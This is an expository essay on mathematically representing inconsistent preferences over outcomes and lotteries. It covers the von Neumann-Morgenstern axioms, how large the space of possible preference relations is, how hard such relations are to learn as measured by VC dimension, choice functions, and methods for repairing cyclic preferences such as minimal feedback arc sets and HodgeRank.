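# Representing inconsistent preferences mathematically, and modelling incoherent AI agents with them

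## What are consistent preferences over lotteries, and how can they fail?

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, firms or computer programs, choose, or ought to choose, among options with uncertain results. In the standard description, each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities). Economists, game theorists and AI researchers all use this description.

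Utilities can represent only preferences that fit together in a particular way. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Their utilities would have to satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The person still has preferences and makes choices, and somebody else may want to predict those choices, trade with the person, or help them. That requires some other mathematical object to use in place of utilities.

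### Lotteries and preference relations

A lottery p is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. It gives each outcome x a probability p(x), and these probabilities add up to 1. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes an outcome to be a description of the world full enough to include everything the agent cares about. Getting x for certain is also a lottery, with p(x) = 1. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle. Each corner is a lottery that gives one outcome for certain, and each point inside the triangle is a lottery in which all three outcomes are possible.

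Two lotteries can be mixed. The mixture αp + (1−α)r means playing p with probability α and r otherwise, and in it each outcome x has probability αp(x) + (1−α)r(x). This treats a gamble in two stages as the same thing as a one-stage gamble with the same final chances. (Some textbooks list that as a separate axiom. Here it is part of what a lottery is.)

A preference relation is the set of ordered pairs (p, q) for which the agent holds p at least as good as q, written p ≿ q. The other comparisons follow from it:

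- p ≻ q, strict preference: p ≿ q, but not q ≿ p.
- p ∼ q, indifference: p ≿ q and q ≿ p.
- p ∥ q, incomparability: neither p ≿ q nor q ≿ p.

The definition of a preference relation doesn't require consistency, so the set of pairs can contain cycles or leave some lotteries uncompared.

### The four axioms and what they buy

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a preference relation comes from utilities exactly when it meets four conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

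1. Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other: p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
2. Transitivity. If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
3. Independence. Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into p and q does not change which one the agent prefers. For every α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r.
4. Continuity. Small changes in probabilities do not make a strict preference jump to its opposite. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.

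Independence can be stated in stronger or weaker forms. Gustafsson notes that, alongside the other three axioms, it is enough to require that if p ≻ q, the same strict preference holds between the mixtures. Requiring only that the mixtures not *reverse* the preference is too weak.

The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, with one number for each outcome, such that for all lotteries p and q

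p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where the sums run over the outcomes. The function is unique except for its unit and its zero point. If u works, so does v = k·u + m for any m and any positive k, and nothing else does. Temperature scales behave the same way: 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" has no meaning that survives a change of scale, while comparisons between *gaps* in temperature do.

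That was more than many economists had thought possible. At the start of the twentieth century the "ordinalists", Vilfredo Pareto among them, argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, your utilities might be 3, 2 and 1, but according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* an ordinalist would find 100, 0 and −8 just as good. Frank Ramsey found in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered, that choices between gambles can reveal more than this order.

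Take the drinks again. The unit and zero are free, so set u(tea) = 1 and u(milk) = 0. Now offer the agent coffee for certain against a lottery with probability α of tea and otherwise milk, and vary α until the agent is indifferent. Under the four axioms there is exactly one such point. Say it is 0.6. Then u(coffee) = 0.6, and these three numbers settle every comparison between lotteries over the three drinks, including ones nobody has ever put to the agent. For example:

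- p: 20% tea, 70% coffee, 10% milk. Expected utility 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62.
- q: 60% tea, 40% milk. Expected utility 0.60.

So the agent prefers p. The axioms give the same answer without any utilities. Coffee is exactly as good as a 60/40 gamble on tea and milk, so by independence the agent can replace the 70% chance of coffee in p with a 70% chance of that gamble and be no worse off. This turns p into 62% tea and 38% milk, which is q with a little more tea and a little less milk. If the point of indifference had been 0.5, the expected utility of p would have been only 0.55 and the agent would have preferred q, although the order of the drinks would have been the same. The ordinalists were right that the order of the drinks doesn't determine which lottery the agent prefers, but they overlooked the information in its preferences over gambles.

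In the triangle of lotteries, lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and the lines for different utilities are parallel, so preference increases in the same direction everywhere. A consistent agent's preferences are therefore very simple, and they lose some of that simplicity with each axiom the agent violates.

### One failure of each axiom

Preferences can violate transitivity by forming a cycle. Gustafsson retells a story from the 1950s about a candidate with three job offers: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, and assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is a lot of money. By transitivity, the first two preferences would make full at least as good as assistant, which contradicts the third.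 None of the three comparisons looks silly on its own, which is typical of such cases. Majority voting can also produce a cycle. If a third of a group ranks the options a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the last third c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two thirds to one third. An agent that decides every comparison by majority vote among three criteria can have cyclic preferences in the same way.

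Some preference cycles disappear when the options are described in more detail. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying would be cowardly. Staying home counts as cowardly only when the alternative was the mountains. If we split "home" into two outcomes, with and without cowardice, the three choices no longer form a cycle. The pseudonymous researcher niplav (2023) points out that if outcomes are whole histories of the universe, every behaviour fits some utility function. So a charge of incoherence always depends on how the options are described, and anyone who makes the charge should be able to defend that description.

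*An incomparable pair.* Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange may be indifferent or may have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. A single choice won't tell an observer which, since the person might pick up either fruit in both cases. His test is to make one option slightly worse. Take a penny away along with the apple. A person who was indifferent now prefers the orange. A person with a gap still cannot rank the two, although the apple alone is plainly better than the apple minus a penny. (Gustafsson offers this as a stipulation about how to use the words, and it is a sensible one, because without some such test the distinction would make no practical difference.)

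Preferences between lotteries can have gaps as well. Gustafsson cites Robert Aumann's example of a person who prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble when coffee is unlikely. A consistent agent would switch at one exact probability, but for a range of probabilities this person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Some gaps close after a little thought, but others may never close, such as the one between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Utilities can't represent any gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and equality already means indifference.

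Continuity fails if you prefer two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, but will accept no chance of death, however small, for the second bar. No lottery that gives two bars with probability α below 1, and death otherwise, is then better than one bar for sure. Gustafsson uses this case to introduce the axiom. Few people live by this preference, though it sounds reasonable, since walking to the shop for more candy also carries some risk of death. An agent that did live by it could still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, for example by comparing the chances of death first and counting candy bars only to break ties. No single utility function can describe that agent's preferences, but a pair of numbers for each outcome, compared one after the other, can.

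*The Allais choices.* The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. There are four lotteries, here with the prizes in dollars:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

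Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they would rather be certain of a fortune than run even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer L4 to L3, because either lottery will probably pay nothing and L4 offers the bigger prize.

Now let s be $1 million for sure, and let t be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Then

- L1 = 0.11 s + 0.89 ($1 million) and L2 = 0.11 t + 0.89 ($1 million);
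- L3 = 0.11 s + 0.89 ($0) and L4 = 0.11 t + 0.89 ($0).

By independence, L1 ≻ L2 implies s ≻ t, which in turn implies L3 ≻ L4. But these people prefer L4 to L3. Assigning utilities leads to the same contradiction, because the first choice requires 0.11 u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

An agent can choose this way and still satisfy the other three axioms. Gustafsson argues that such choices are a mistake, while the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended them. The pattern is common, which matters more than this dispute for anyone who wants to describe how people actually choose.

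### A cycle with strengths

The preferences in a cycle can differ in strength. For example, an agent might prefer a to b with strength 2, b to c with strength 2, and c to a with strength 1, which we will call the 2–2–1 cycle. The strengths add information to the preference relation, which contains only the three directions and would be the same if the strengths were 1, 1 and 1, or 50, 3 and 7.

The strength of a preference could be the most an agent would pay to act on it, so strength 2 would mean that the agent pays up to two dollars to exchange b for a. This assumes that money trades off against the outcomes at the same rate, however much the agent has already paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector with cyclic preferences who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. She can lose money without end, which is the idea behind the money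 pump. Gustafsson has a related idea, that to prefer one thing strictly is to prefer it "with some margin", so that it could get a little worse and still be preferred. Strength could instead be how reliably the agent picks a over b in repeated choices. The two measures can give different results, since an agent might pick a every time and still not pay more than a cent for it.

For a consistent agent, the strength of a preference can also be read as a difference in utility. That reading fails for the 2–2–1 cycle because utility differences add up. If a is 2 better than b, and b is 2 better than c, then a should be 4 better than c. In the cycle, a is 1 *worse* than c, a discrepancy of 5. The three strengths also don't determine, without some further rule, how the agent compares c for certain with an even chance of a or b.

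### What a representation has to do

In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav looks for a better way to represent preferences than a utility function. He wants a set of mathematical structures that can encode preferences violating any combination of the axioms (four axioms give up to fifteen combinations). Each inconsistent preference should correspond to exactly one structure in the set, and the consistent preferences should form a recognisable part of it. He chose the axioms for convenience and doesn't claim that they are the true standard of rationality. He is partly motivated by AI. In a longer post, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, he observes that AI systems usually have no built-in utility function and appear inconsistent, because training selects them for good performance on some measure and not for orderly preferences.

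Even utility functions fail the second condition unless we normalize them, because u and 2u + 3 describe the same agent. We can do this by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, we set every utility to 0.

The preference relation itself, taken as a set of ordered pairs, trivially meets all three conditions. It encodes every violation, is different for every preference, and includes the consistent relations as a subset. So the difficulty must come from a further requirement. In the longer post, niplav calls it an open problem to find a structure that encodes all inconsistent preferences over lotteries and is still computationally tractable.

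"Tractable" involves three further tests. The first is whether the object has a finite description. A utility function over n outcomes does, because it is a list of n numbers, two of which can be set by convention.

Whether anyone can estimate the object from finite data is a separate question. As the drinks example showed, n − 2 points of indifference are enough for a consistent agent. Those points determine its preferences over unseen lotteries only because the axioms relate preferences across lotteries, and some of those relations fail for an agent that violates the axioms. niplav also cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an action is equally compatible with a preference for it and with a systematic bias that caused it. Estimation therefore requires assumptions about how the agent errs, whatever the object.

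Finally, inconsistent preferences can fail to predict an agent's choices. If an agent maximises expected utility, its utilities determine its choice from any menu, except when options tie. A cyclic relation over a, b and c determines the choice from any pair but not from all three, because the agent prefers some other option to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such a relation does not guide choice at all. An agent's preference between a and b can also depend on the menu. niplav lists the case of an agent that ranks a above b when those are the only options, but b above a when c is also available. No single preference relation can record this, because its pairs contain no information about what else was available.

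## Why are inconsistent preferences harder to represent than consistent ones?

We can represent any preferences, however inconsistent, by listing their ordered pairs. The length of the list depends on how many options the agent compares.

### Finitely many outcomes

We leave lotteries aside for now and consider an agent that only compares n outcomes with one another. If its preferences are consistent and it is never indifferent, it ranks the outcomes from best to worst, and there are n! such rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). There are far more arbitrary relations, 2^(n²), because each of the n² ordered pairs (x, y), including pairs such as (x, x), can be either in the relation or not. niplav draws each relation as a directed graph, with a dot for every outcome and an arrow for every pair in the relation.

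Relations can contain ties and gaps as well as cycles, and rankings can contain none of these, so cycles explain only part of the difference between n! and 2^(n²). The middle column of the table therefore counts only the relations in which the agent strictly prefers one outcome in every pair. These relations can differ from rankings only by being intransitive. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is roughly the length of the shortest code that gives every ranking or relation its own label.

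| Outcomes | Strict rankings | A strict preference in every pair | All relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 (2.6 bits) | 8 (3 bits) | 512 (9 bits) |
| 5 | 120 (6.9 bits) | 1,024 (10 bits) | 33,554,432 (25 bits) |
| 10 | 3,628,800 (21.8 bits) | 3.5 × 10¹³ (45 bits) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ (100 bits) |

With three outcomes, six of the eight relations in the middle column are rankings, and the other two are the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a and its reverse. With ten outcomes, only about one in ten million is a ranking. The extra storage hardly matters, though, because an arbitrary relation on ten outcomes takes a hundred bits, or 13 bytes. Even with a thousand outcomes, a ranking takes about a kilobyte and an arbitrary relation takes 125 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs.

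The large counts are a problem mainly for people who want to go through every case. When niplav first tried to generate all the directed graphs on a few dots, he managed the 65,536 graphs on four dots, but the 33.5 million on five were too many for his laptop and he fell back on random samples. (A later version of the work does cover all of them.)

A more serious problem is that inconsistent preferences take more questions to learn. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. If an agent's preferences are a ranking, 22 well-chosen comparisons are enough to find it, because the rest follow by transitivity. If the agent may have cycles, no answer follows from any others, so an observer has to ask about all 45 pairs. With a thousand outcomes, an ordinary sorting method can find a ranking in fewer than 9,000 comparisons, but an observer who can't rule out cycles has to ask about all 499,500 pairs.

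### Arbitrary relations over lotteries

A consistent agent's preferences over lotteries take little more to describe than its ranking of the outcomes. With n outcomes, once the best and worst are assigned utilities of 1 and 0, the other n − 2 utilities determine every preference between lotteries. An arbitrary preference relation has no such summary, because its preference between any two lotteries may be independent of the rest. Even two outcomes give infinitely many pairs of lotteries, since there is a lottery for every probability between 0 and 1.

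Inconsistent preferences over lotteries can't always be worked out from the preferences between outcomes and their strengths, so recording only those to save space can lose information. niplav tried using one number for each pair of outcomes, and found preferences that no such number fits. Suppose an agent prefers a 75% chance of a (and otherwise b) to a 25% chance of a, but prefers a 30% chance of a to a 70% chance. The first preference requires a to be better than b, and the second requires b to be better than a. Storing two numbers for the pair, one for each direction, wouldn't tell us which direction applies to which lotteries.

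Perhaps a cleverer list of numbers would do. The following argument, due in its essentials to Georg Cantor, excludes every finite list.

1. A pair of lotteries over n outcomes consists of finitely many real numbers, and there are exactly as many such pairs as there are real numbers. So we can give each real number r its own pair of lotteries, π(r), in such a way that every pair has a number.
2. Suppose that every preference relation had a real number as its name, and write R(r) for the relation with the name r.
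3. Build a new relation D as follows. For each r, put the pair π(r) into D if R(r) does not contain it, and leave it out if R(r) does.
4. D disagrees with R(r) about the pair π(r), whatever r is. So D has no name, which contradicts the assumption.

There are more relations over lotteries than there are real numbers, so a single real number can't serve as a unique label for every relation. Using a finite list or even an infinite sequence of real numbers as each label doesn't help, because interleaving the digits encodes all the numbers as a single real number without loss. There are therefore also more relations than there are such lists or sequences.

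Even without cycles, there are more possible preferences than real numbers. For any set A of lotteries, imagine an agent that prefers every lottery in A to every lottery outside it and is otherwise indifferent. This agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Each choice of A gives a different agent, except when A is empty or contains every lottery. Cantor's argument applies to sets of lotteries just as it does to sets of pairs, so these agents outnumber the real numbers. None of them has cyclic preferences, but almost all of them violate continuity and independence.

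niplav's own example of an unmanageable relation turns out to be of this kind. A real number is computable if some program can print its digits to any length. The numbers 1/3, 0.6 and π/4 are all computable, but there are only countably many programs, so almost all real numbers are not. niplav's agent strictly prefers one gamble on a and b to another if and only if the probability of a is computable in the preferred gamble and uncomputable in the other. If the agent is indifferent in all other cases, its preferences are complete and transitive, and they have a one-line description. The trouble is that nobody can apply it, because no number of digits settles whether a probability is computable. An experimenter who offered this agent gambles with odds like 0.6 would conclude that it was indifferent to everything. niplav calls the example pathological, which is fair, although most relations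 are worse: there are only countably many sentences, so nearly all relations have no definition of any length.

### Continuous relations

Continuity excludes niplav's agent. The useful form here, closedness, is slightly stronger than the axiom about mixtures. A relation ≿ is closed if p ≿ q whenever the lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and pₖ ≿ qₖ for every k. A closed relation can still contain cycles, leave pairs uncompared or include the Allais choices.

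There are no more closed relations than real numbers. We can treat each pair of lotteries as a point in space and draw a ball of every rational radius around every point with rational coordinates. There are countably many of these balls. For a given relation, we mark a ball 1 if it contains a pair in the relation and 0 if it doesn't. If the relation is closed and a pair is outside it, all pairs close enough to that pair are also outside the relation, so that pair lies in a ball marked 0. The relation is therefore exactly the set of pairs that lie in no ball marked 0, so the marks determine it. They form an infinite string of bits, which a real number can encode.

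*Preference Identification* (2018), a paper on estimating preferences from choices, gives a stronger result in a lemma: the continuous relations form a compact metrizable space. This means we can define a distance between relations such that, for any tolerance, some finite list of relations includes one within that tolerance of any given relation. The distance also suits estimation, since agents with similar preferences should make similar choices, and nobody could learn preferences from finite data if they didn't.

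The finite list may still be impractically long. If we round all probabilities to whole percentages, three outcomes give 5,151 lotteries and about 26.5 million ordered pairs. At one bit per pair, an arbitrary relation takes 3.3 megabytes. Describing a consistent agent with the same three outcomes takes one utility, which is 7 bits to two decimal places. With ten outcomes, the consistent agent can be described with eight utilities, while the table of pairs has about 2 × 10²⁵ entries, more than anyone could store. So continuity makes a description possible in principle, but a short description requires further assumptions about the agent.

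### Learning preferences from finitely many choices

The length of a preference's description also affects how much data is needed to estimate the preference. *Recovering utility* (2023) treats a preference as a classifier in the machine-learning sense, because a preference sorts every pair (x, y) into one of two classes, x ≿ y or y ≻ x. Estimating the preference then means choosing a classifier from a set of candidates, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard measure of how rich that set is.

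Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain the VC dimension with a story about a theorist and a journal editor. Alice, the theorist, has a theory, meaning a set of preference relations, such as all those that come from utilities. She gives somebody a questionnaire of k pairs, and the answers fit her theory. Bob, the editor, suspects that she chose the questions so that any answers would have fitted. The theory *shatters* the questionnaire if every one of the 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers agrees with some relation in the theory, and in that case Bob should be unimpressed. The VC dimension is the size of the largest questionnaire that the theory shatters, or infinite if it shatters questionnaires of every size. Once Alice asks more questions than the VC dimension, some possible answers would have refuted her theory, whichever questions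 she chose.

For strict rankings of ten outcomes, the VC dimension is nine. Each outcome can be drawn as a dot, and each question as a line joining the two outcomes it compares. If the lines form no closed loop, every pattern of answers fits some ranking, but if they do form one, answers that run in a circle around it fit none. Ten dots can be joined by at most nine lines without forming a loop. For an agent that may choose either outcome in every pair, the VC dimension is 45, because there are 45 pairs and any combination of answers is possible. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out, the VC dimension of a finite set is never more than the base-2 logarithm of its size, so the bits in the table above are upper limits on the VC dimension.

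For lotteries under expected utility, p ≿ q if and only if Σ (p(x) − q(x))u(x) ≥ 0, so each question can be represented by its list of differences p(x) − q(x). These differences sum to zero, so only n − 1 of them are free. With n or more questions, the lists are therefore linearly dependent: some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, is zero. The same weighted sum of the expected-utility differences must also be zero, but we can use the signs of the weights to choose answers that would require it to be negative. No utilities fit those answers, so the VC dimension is n − 1. For ten outcomes it is nine again, although there are now infinitely many questions. For arbitrary relations over lotteries it is infinite, because any answers to any number of different questions fit some relation.

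The reason to care about this number is a theorem from machine learning that Basu and Echenique adapt to preferences. Suppose an analyst sees an agent's answers to questions that come independently from some unknown distribution, and has to predict its answers to further questions from the same distribution. A theory is *learnable* if there is a method of prediction and a sample size that work for every agent in the theory and every distribution: with probability at least 1 − δ, the method gets at most a fraction ε of new answers wrong. The theorem (which needs a technical condition on the theory) is that a theory is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The sample has to be of the order of

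(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a consistent agent with ten outcomes and ε and δ both at 5%, this comes to about 240 comparisons, up to a constant factor. For arbitrary relations, no number of comparisons is sufficient, because the answers about some pairs reveal nothing about the pairs that haven't been tested.

Completeness and transitivity alone don't limit the VC dimension. Even for preferences over the numbers on a line, we can choose k pairs, for any k, in which no number occurs twice, and any answers will fit some ranking of those 2k numbers. Adding independence does limit the VC dimension. Basu and Echenique's calculations are for bets on events whose probabilities aren't given, such as the weather, and assume an agent that values payoffs linearly. If such an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, the VC dimension is at most one more than the number of states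 of the world, even without continuity. Basu and Echenique note that their methods also apply to lotteries.

Weakening independence can make the VC dimension much larger, or even infinite. In *max–min* expected utility, the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility, which is one way to explain why people prefer bets with known odds. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they even satisfy independence when bets are mixed with a sure payoff. Yet with three or more states the VC dimension is infinite. Choquet expected utility, in which the agent's beliefs need not add up as probabilities do, has a finite VC dimension that grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, 11 comparisons are enough for some possible set of choices to refute ordinary expected utility, while the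 Choquet model needs more than 250. With twenty states, the Choquet model needs more than 180,000.

An infinite VC dimension is a worst-case result, and there are ways around it. Basu and Echenique suggest restricting the model, for example by limiting how many extreme distributions a max–min agent may consider. Choosing which questions the agent faces may also help. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which the preferences that fit a growing set of choices converge to the agent's own. This is compatible with an infinite VC dimension because the sample size needed can differ between agents.

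Some agents with cyclic preferences are easy to learn. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studied committees that choose between pairs of alternatives by majority vote, where each member votes according to a ranking. Such a committee can have cyclic preferences, as we saw with the three voters. Salant found cases in which past decisions never allow an observer to predict any further decision with certainty. But an observer can approximately predict a three-member committee's choices after a number of examples that grows only linearly with the number of alternatives. This is plausible because three rankings of a thousand alternatives take about 25,600 bits to describe, whereas a free choice in every pair takes 499,500. Preferences over lotteries can also be described compactly if each "member" is a utility function, because three lists of n numbers then describe the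 whole agent.

Inconsistent preferences are hard to learn when we allow every violation of consistency at once, without assuming anything about what produces it. Cycles alone don't make preferences hard to learn. An agent that takes a majority vote among three criteria may have cyclic preferences and still be fairly predictable. A max–min agent may be impossible to learn in this sense even though it has no cycles.

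### Choices that depend on the menu

A preference relation cannot represent choices that change with the menu, but a choice function can, because it assigns to every non-empty menu the one option that the agent picks from it.

Three options form three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Only six of them come from choosing the highest option in a ranking. Another six involve a cycle among the pairs. In the remaining 12, the choices from pairs fit a ranking, but the agent doesn't choose the top option from the full menu, so a study of pairs alone would miss the inconsistency.

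Four options form six menus of two, four of three and one of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 possible choice functions, compared with 24 rankings. With ten options, specifying a choice function takes about 2,290 bits, compared with 100 for an arbitrary relation and 22 for a ranking. The number of menus roughly doubles with each new option, so choice functions soon become unmanageable even when the list of outcomes is finite.

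In a well-known example from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. These choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition distinct from the independence axiom for lotteries. It requires an agent that picks an option from one menu to pick the same option from every smaller menu that contains it. A choice function comes from a ranking exactly when it meets this condition. The customer's choices are reasonable, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. A ranking can still represent the choices if steak from a good kitchen counts as a different option.

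In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) leave the options as they are and use several rankings instead. A list of rankings, or *rationales*, explains a choice function if the agent's pick from every menu is the best option there according to at least one of them. The customer's choices require two rationales, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. If a recruiter always hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants, those choices require one rationale for each field. They propose that an explanation is more meaningful when it uses fewer rationales.

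With N options, N − 1 rationales are always enough. If b is an option the agent does *not* pick from the full menu, then each of the other N − 1 options can have a ranking that puts it first and b second. When the agent picks an option a other than b, the ranking with a first explains the choice. When it picks b, some option x must be missing from the menu, and b is the best available option in the ranking that puts x first.

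Kalai and colleagues also proved that, as N grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rationales tends to zero. That makes the result less encouraging than it first sounds. With three options, the ranking a, b, c and its reverse together explain 16 of the 24 choice functions, including the two rankings themselves and some whose pairwise choices form a cycle, in either direction. If we know only that an agent uses these two rationales, we can rule out only that it picks b from the full menu. To predict its choices, we also need to know which rationale it applies to which menu, and that assignment contains most of the information. With ten options, the nine rankings account for at most 196 of the 2,290 bits needed to specify a choice function.

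The number of rationales can also be a poor guide to how complicated an agent is. Somebody who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows a very simple rule, but explaining their choices from a list of N wines takes log₂ N rationales, rounded up, or four for 16 wines. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale takes more than 9,400 rationales when there are 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues concede that such an explanation fits no intuitive account of the voter, who may simply be balancing two opposite considerations. They call their approach crude and ask for more structured versions.

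The number of possible menus causes little difficulty if the choices come from a ranking. In *Learnability and rationality of choice*, Kalai (2003) proved that choice functions based on rankings of N alternatives can be learned from a number of examples proportional to N, and that no class of choice functions that treats all alternatives alike does better. Without any restriction on the choices, an observer would have to ask about each of the 1,013 menus that contain at least two of ten options, because the choice from one menu would not help predict the choices from the others.

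Much of the later work on choice from menus looks for restrictions between these extremes. In models of limited attention, for example, the agent has one stable ranking but may not consider everything on the menu, and picks the best of what it does consider. Our restaurant customer might always prefer steak but only think of ordering it when the menu looks ambitious. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) fits models of this sort to observed choices using constraint programming, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The ranking still takes few bits, so the length of the whole description depends on the complexity of the rule that determines what the agent notices.

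## How can inconsistent preferences over a finite list of outcomes be represented and repaired?

For a finite list of outcomes, niplav's graphs of dots and arrows can represent all of an agent's preferences. A single arrow from x to y means the agent strictly prefers x to y, arrows in both directions mean it is indifferent, and no arrow means it cannot compare the two.

Only completeness and transitivity can fail for preferences over a finite list of outcomes, because independence and continuity are about lotteries. A cyclic preference is a loop of one-way arrows. If the agent is consistent and never indifferent, exactly one arrow joins each pair of dots, and we can put the dots in a line so that all the arrows point the same way.

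Somebody advising the agent, or acting for it, may want the consistent ranking closest to its actual preferences. We call a method for finding this ranking a *repair*. niplav compares two repairs, which measure closeness differently.

### Changing as few arrows as possible

The minimal-edit repair returns the ranking that takes the fewest edits to reach from the agent's graph. An edit adds or deletes one arrow, so reversing an arrow takes two edits.

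Suppose an agent prefers a to b, a to c, b to c, b to d and c to d, but also prefers d to a. Its preference graph has three loops, and all of them include the arrow from d to a. Reversing that arrow gives the ranking a, b, c, d, and every other ranking requires reversing more arrows. If the agent instead has only the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, reversing any one of the three arrows gives a ranking (a, b, c; b, c, a; or c, a, b), and the repair doesn't determine which one to pick.

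We can find a closest ranking by deleting as few arrows as possible to break every loop, then adding the missing arrows. A ranking of n outcomes has N = n(n−1)/2 arrows. If the graph has E arrows and we delete m of them to break the loops, E − m remain, so we must add N − E + m to complete the ranking. That makes 2m + N − E edits. Since N and E are fixed, minimizing the edits means minimizing m. Computer scientists call a smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop a *minimum feedback arc set*. niplav proves that the closest rankings are exactly those we can get by deleting one such set and then adding the missing arrows without creating a loop.

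When exactly one arrow joins every two dots, this task is called Slater's problem. niplav cites a 2010 paper by Hudry for Slater's problem being NP-hard, which makes the general repair NP-hard too. A method that solved every case in time polynomial in n would also give polynomial-time methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem. This doesn't matter for short lists, since a computer can check all 3.6 million rankings of ten outcomes, but twenty outcomes have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

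Even a very small graph can have many closest rankings, which seems to me a worse problem than the running time. In an early draft, niplav gives an example with seven outcomes and seven arrows, five of which form a loop, and finds 49 closest rankings. If a graph has n outcomes and no arrows, all n! rankings are equally close. His later counts imply that 28% of the graphs on three outcomes have a single closest ranking, compared with 16% on four and 10% on five. He conjectures that the average number of closest rankings grows without limit, but hasn't been able to prove it.

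Some of these extra answers arise because the repair is designed to return only strict rankings, so it treats indifference as a fault. An agent that is indifferent between ten outcomes satisfies all the axioms, yet the repair can break its 45 ties in 3,628,800 equally good ways.

Knowing the strengths of the preferences can reduce the number of best rankings. In the 2–2–1 cycle, the preference for c over a has strength 1 and the other two have strength 2, so a, b, c is the only ranking that minimises the total strength of the reversed preferences. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proves that this weighted repair is equivalent to John Kemeny's voting rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairwise comparisons. The weighted repair is also NP-hard.

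### Fitting scores to the strengths

Jiang and his co-authors propose a much faster method, HodgeRank. It gives each outcome a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the strengths as well as possible. Write Y(x, y) for the strength of the preference for x over y, so that Y(y, x) = −Y(x, y) and a strength of 0 means indifference. HodgeRank finds the scores s that minimise

Σ (s(x) − s(y) − Y(x, y))²,

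where the sum runs over all pairs that the agent has compared. This is ordinary least squares, the method that statisticians use to fit a line to data, and it takes a time proportional to n³ at most. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so by convention the scores sum to zero. If the comparisons link all the outcomes together, that leaves only one solution.

When the agent has compared every pair, the solution is very simple. The score of x is the sum of its strengths against all the other outcomes, divided by n. For the 2–2–1 cycle:

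- s(a) = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3
- s(b) = (2 − 2)/3 = 0
- s(c) = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

| Preference | Strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| b over c | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| c over a | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The remainder is 5/3 on each of the three arrows, like water circulating steadily around a ring. This is a *Hodge decomposition*, which splits any set of strengths in exactly one way into differences between scores and a cyclic part, in which the flow into each outcome equals the flow out. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. Here the squared strengths sum to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, of which the score differences account for 2/3 and the cyclic part for 25/3. The cyclic part is therefore about 93% of the total, a share that Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio.

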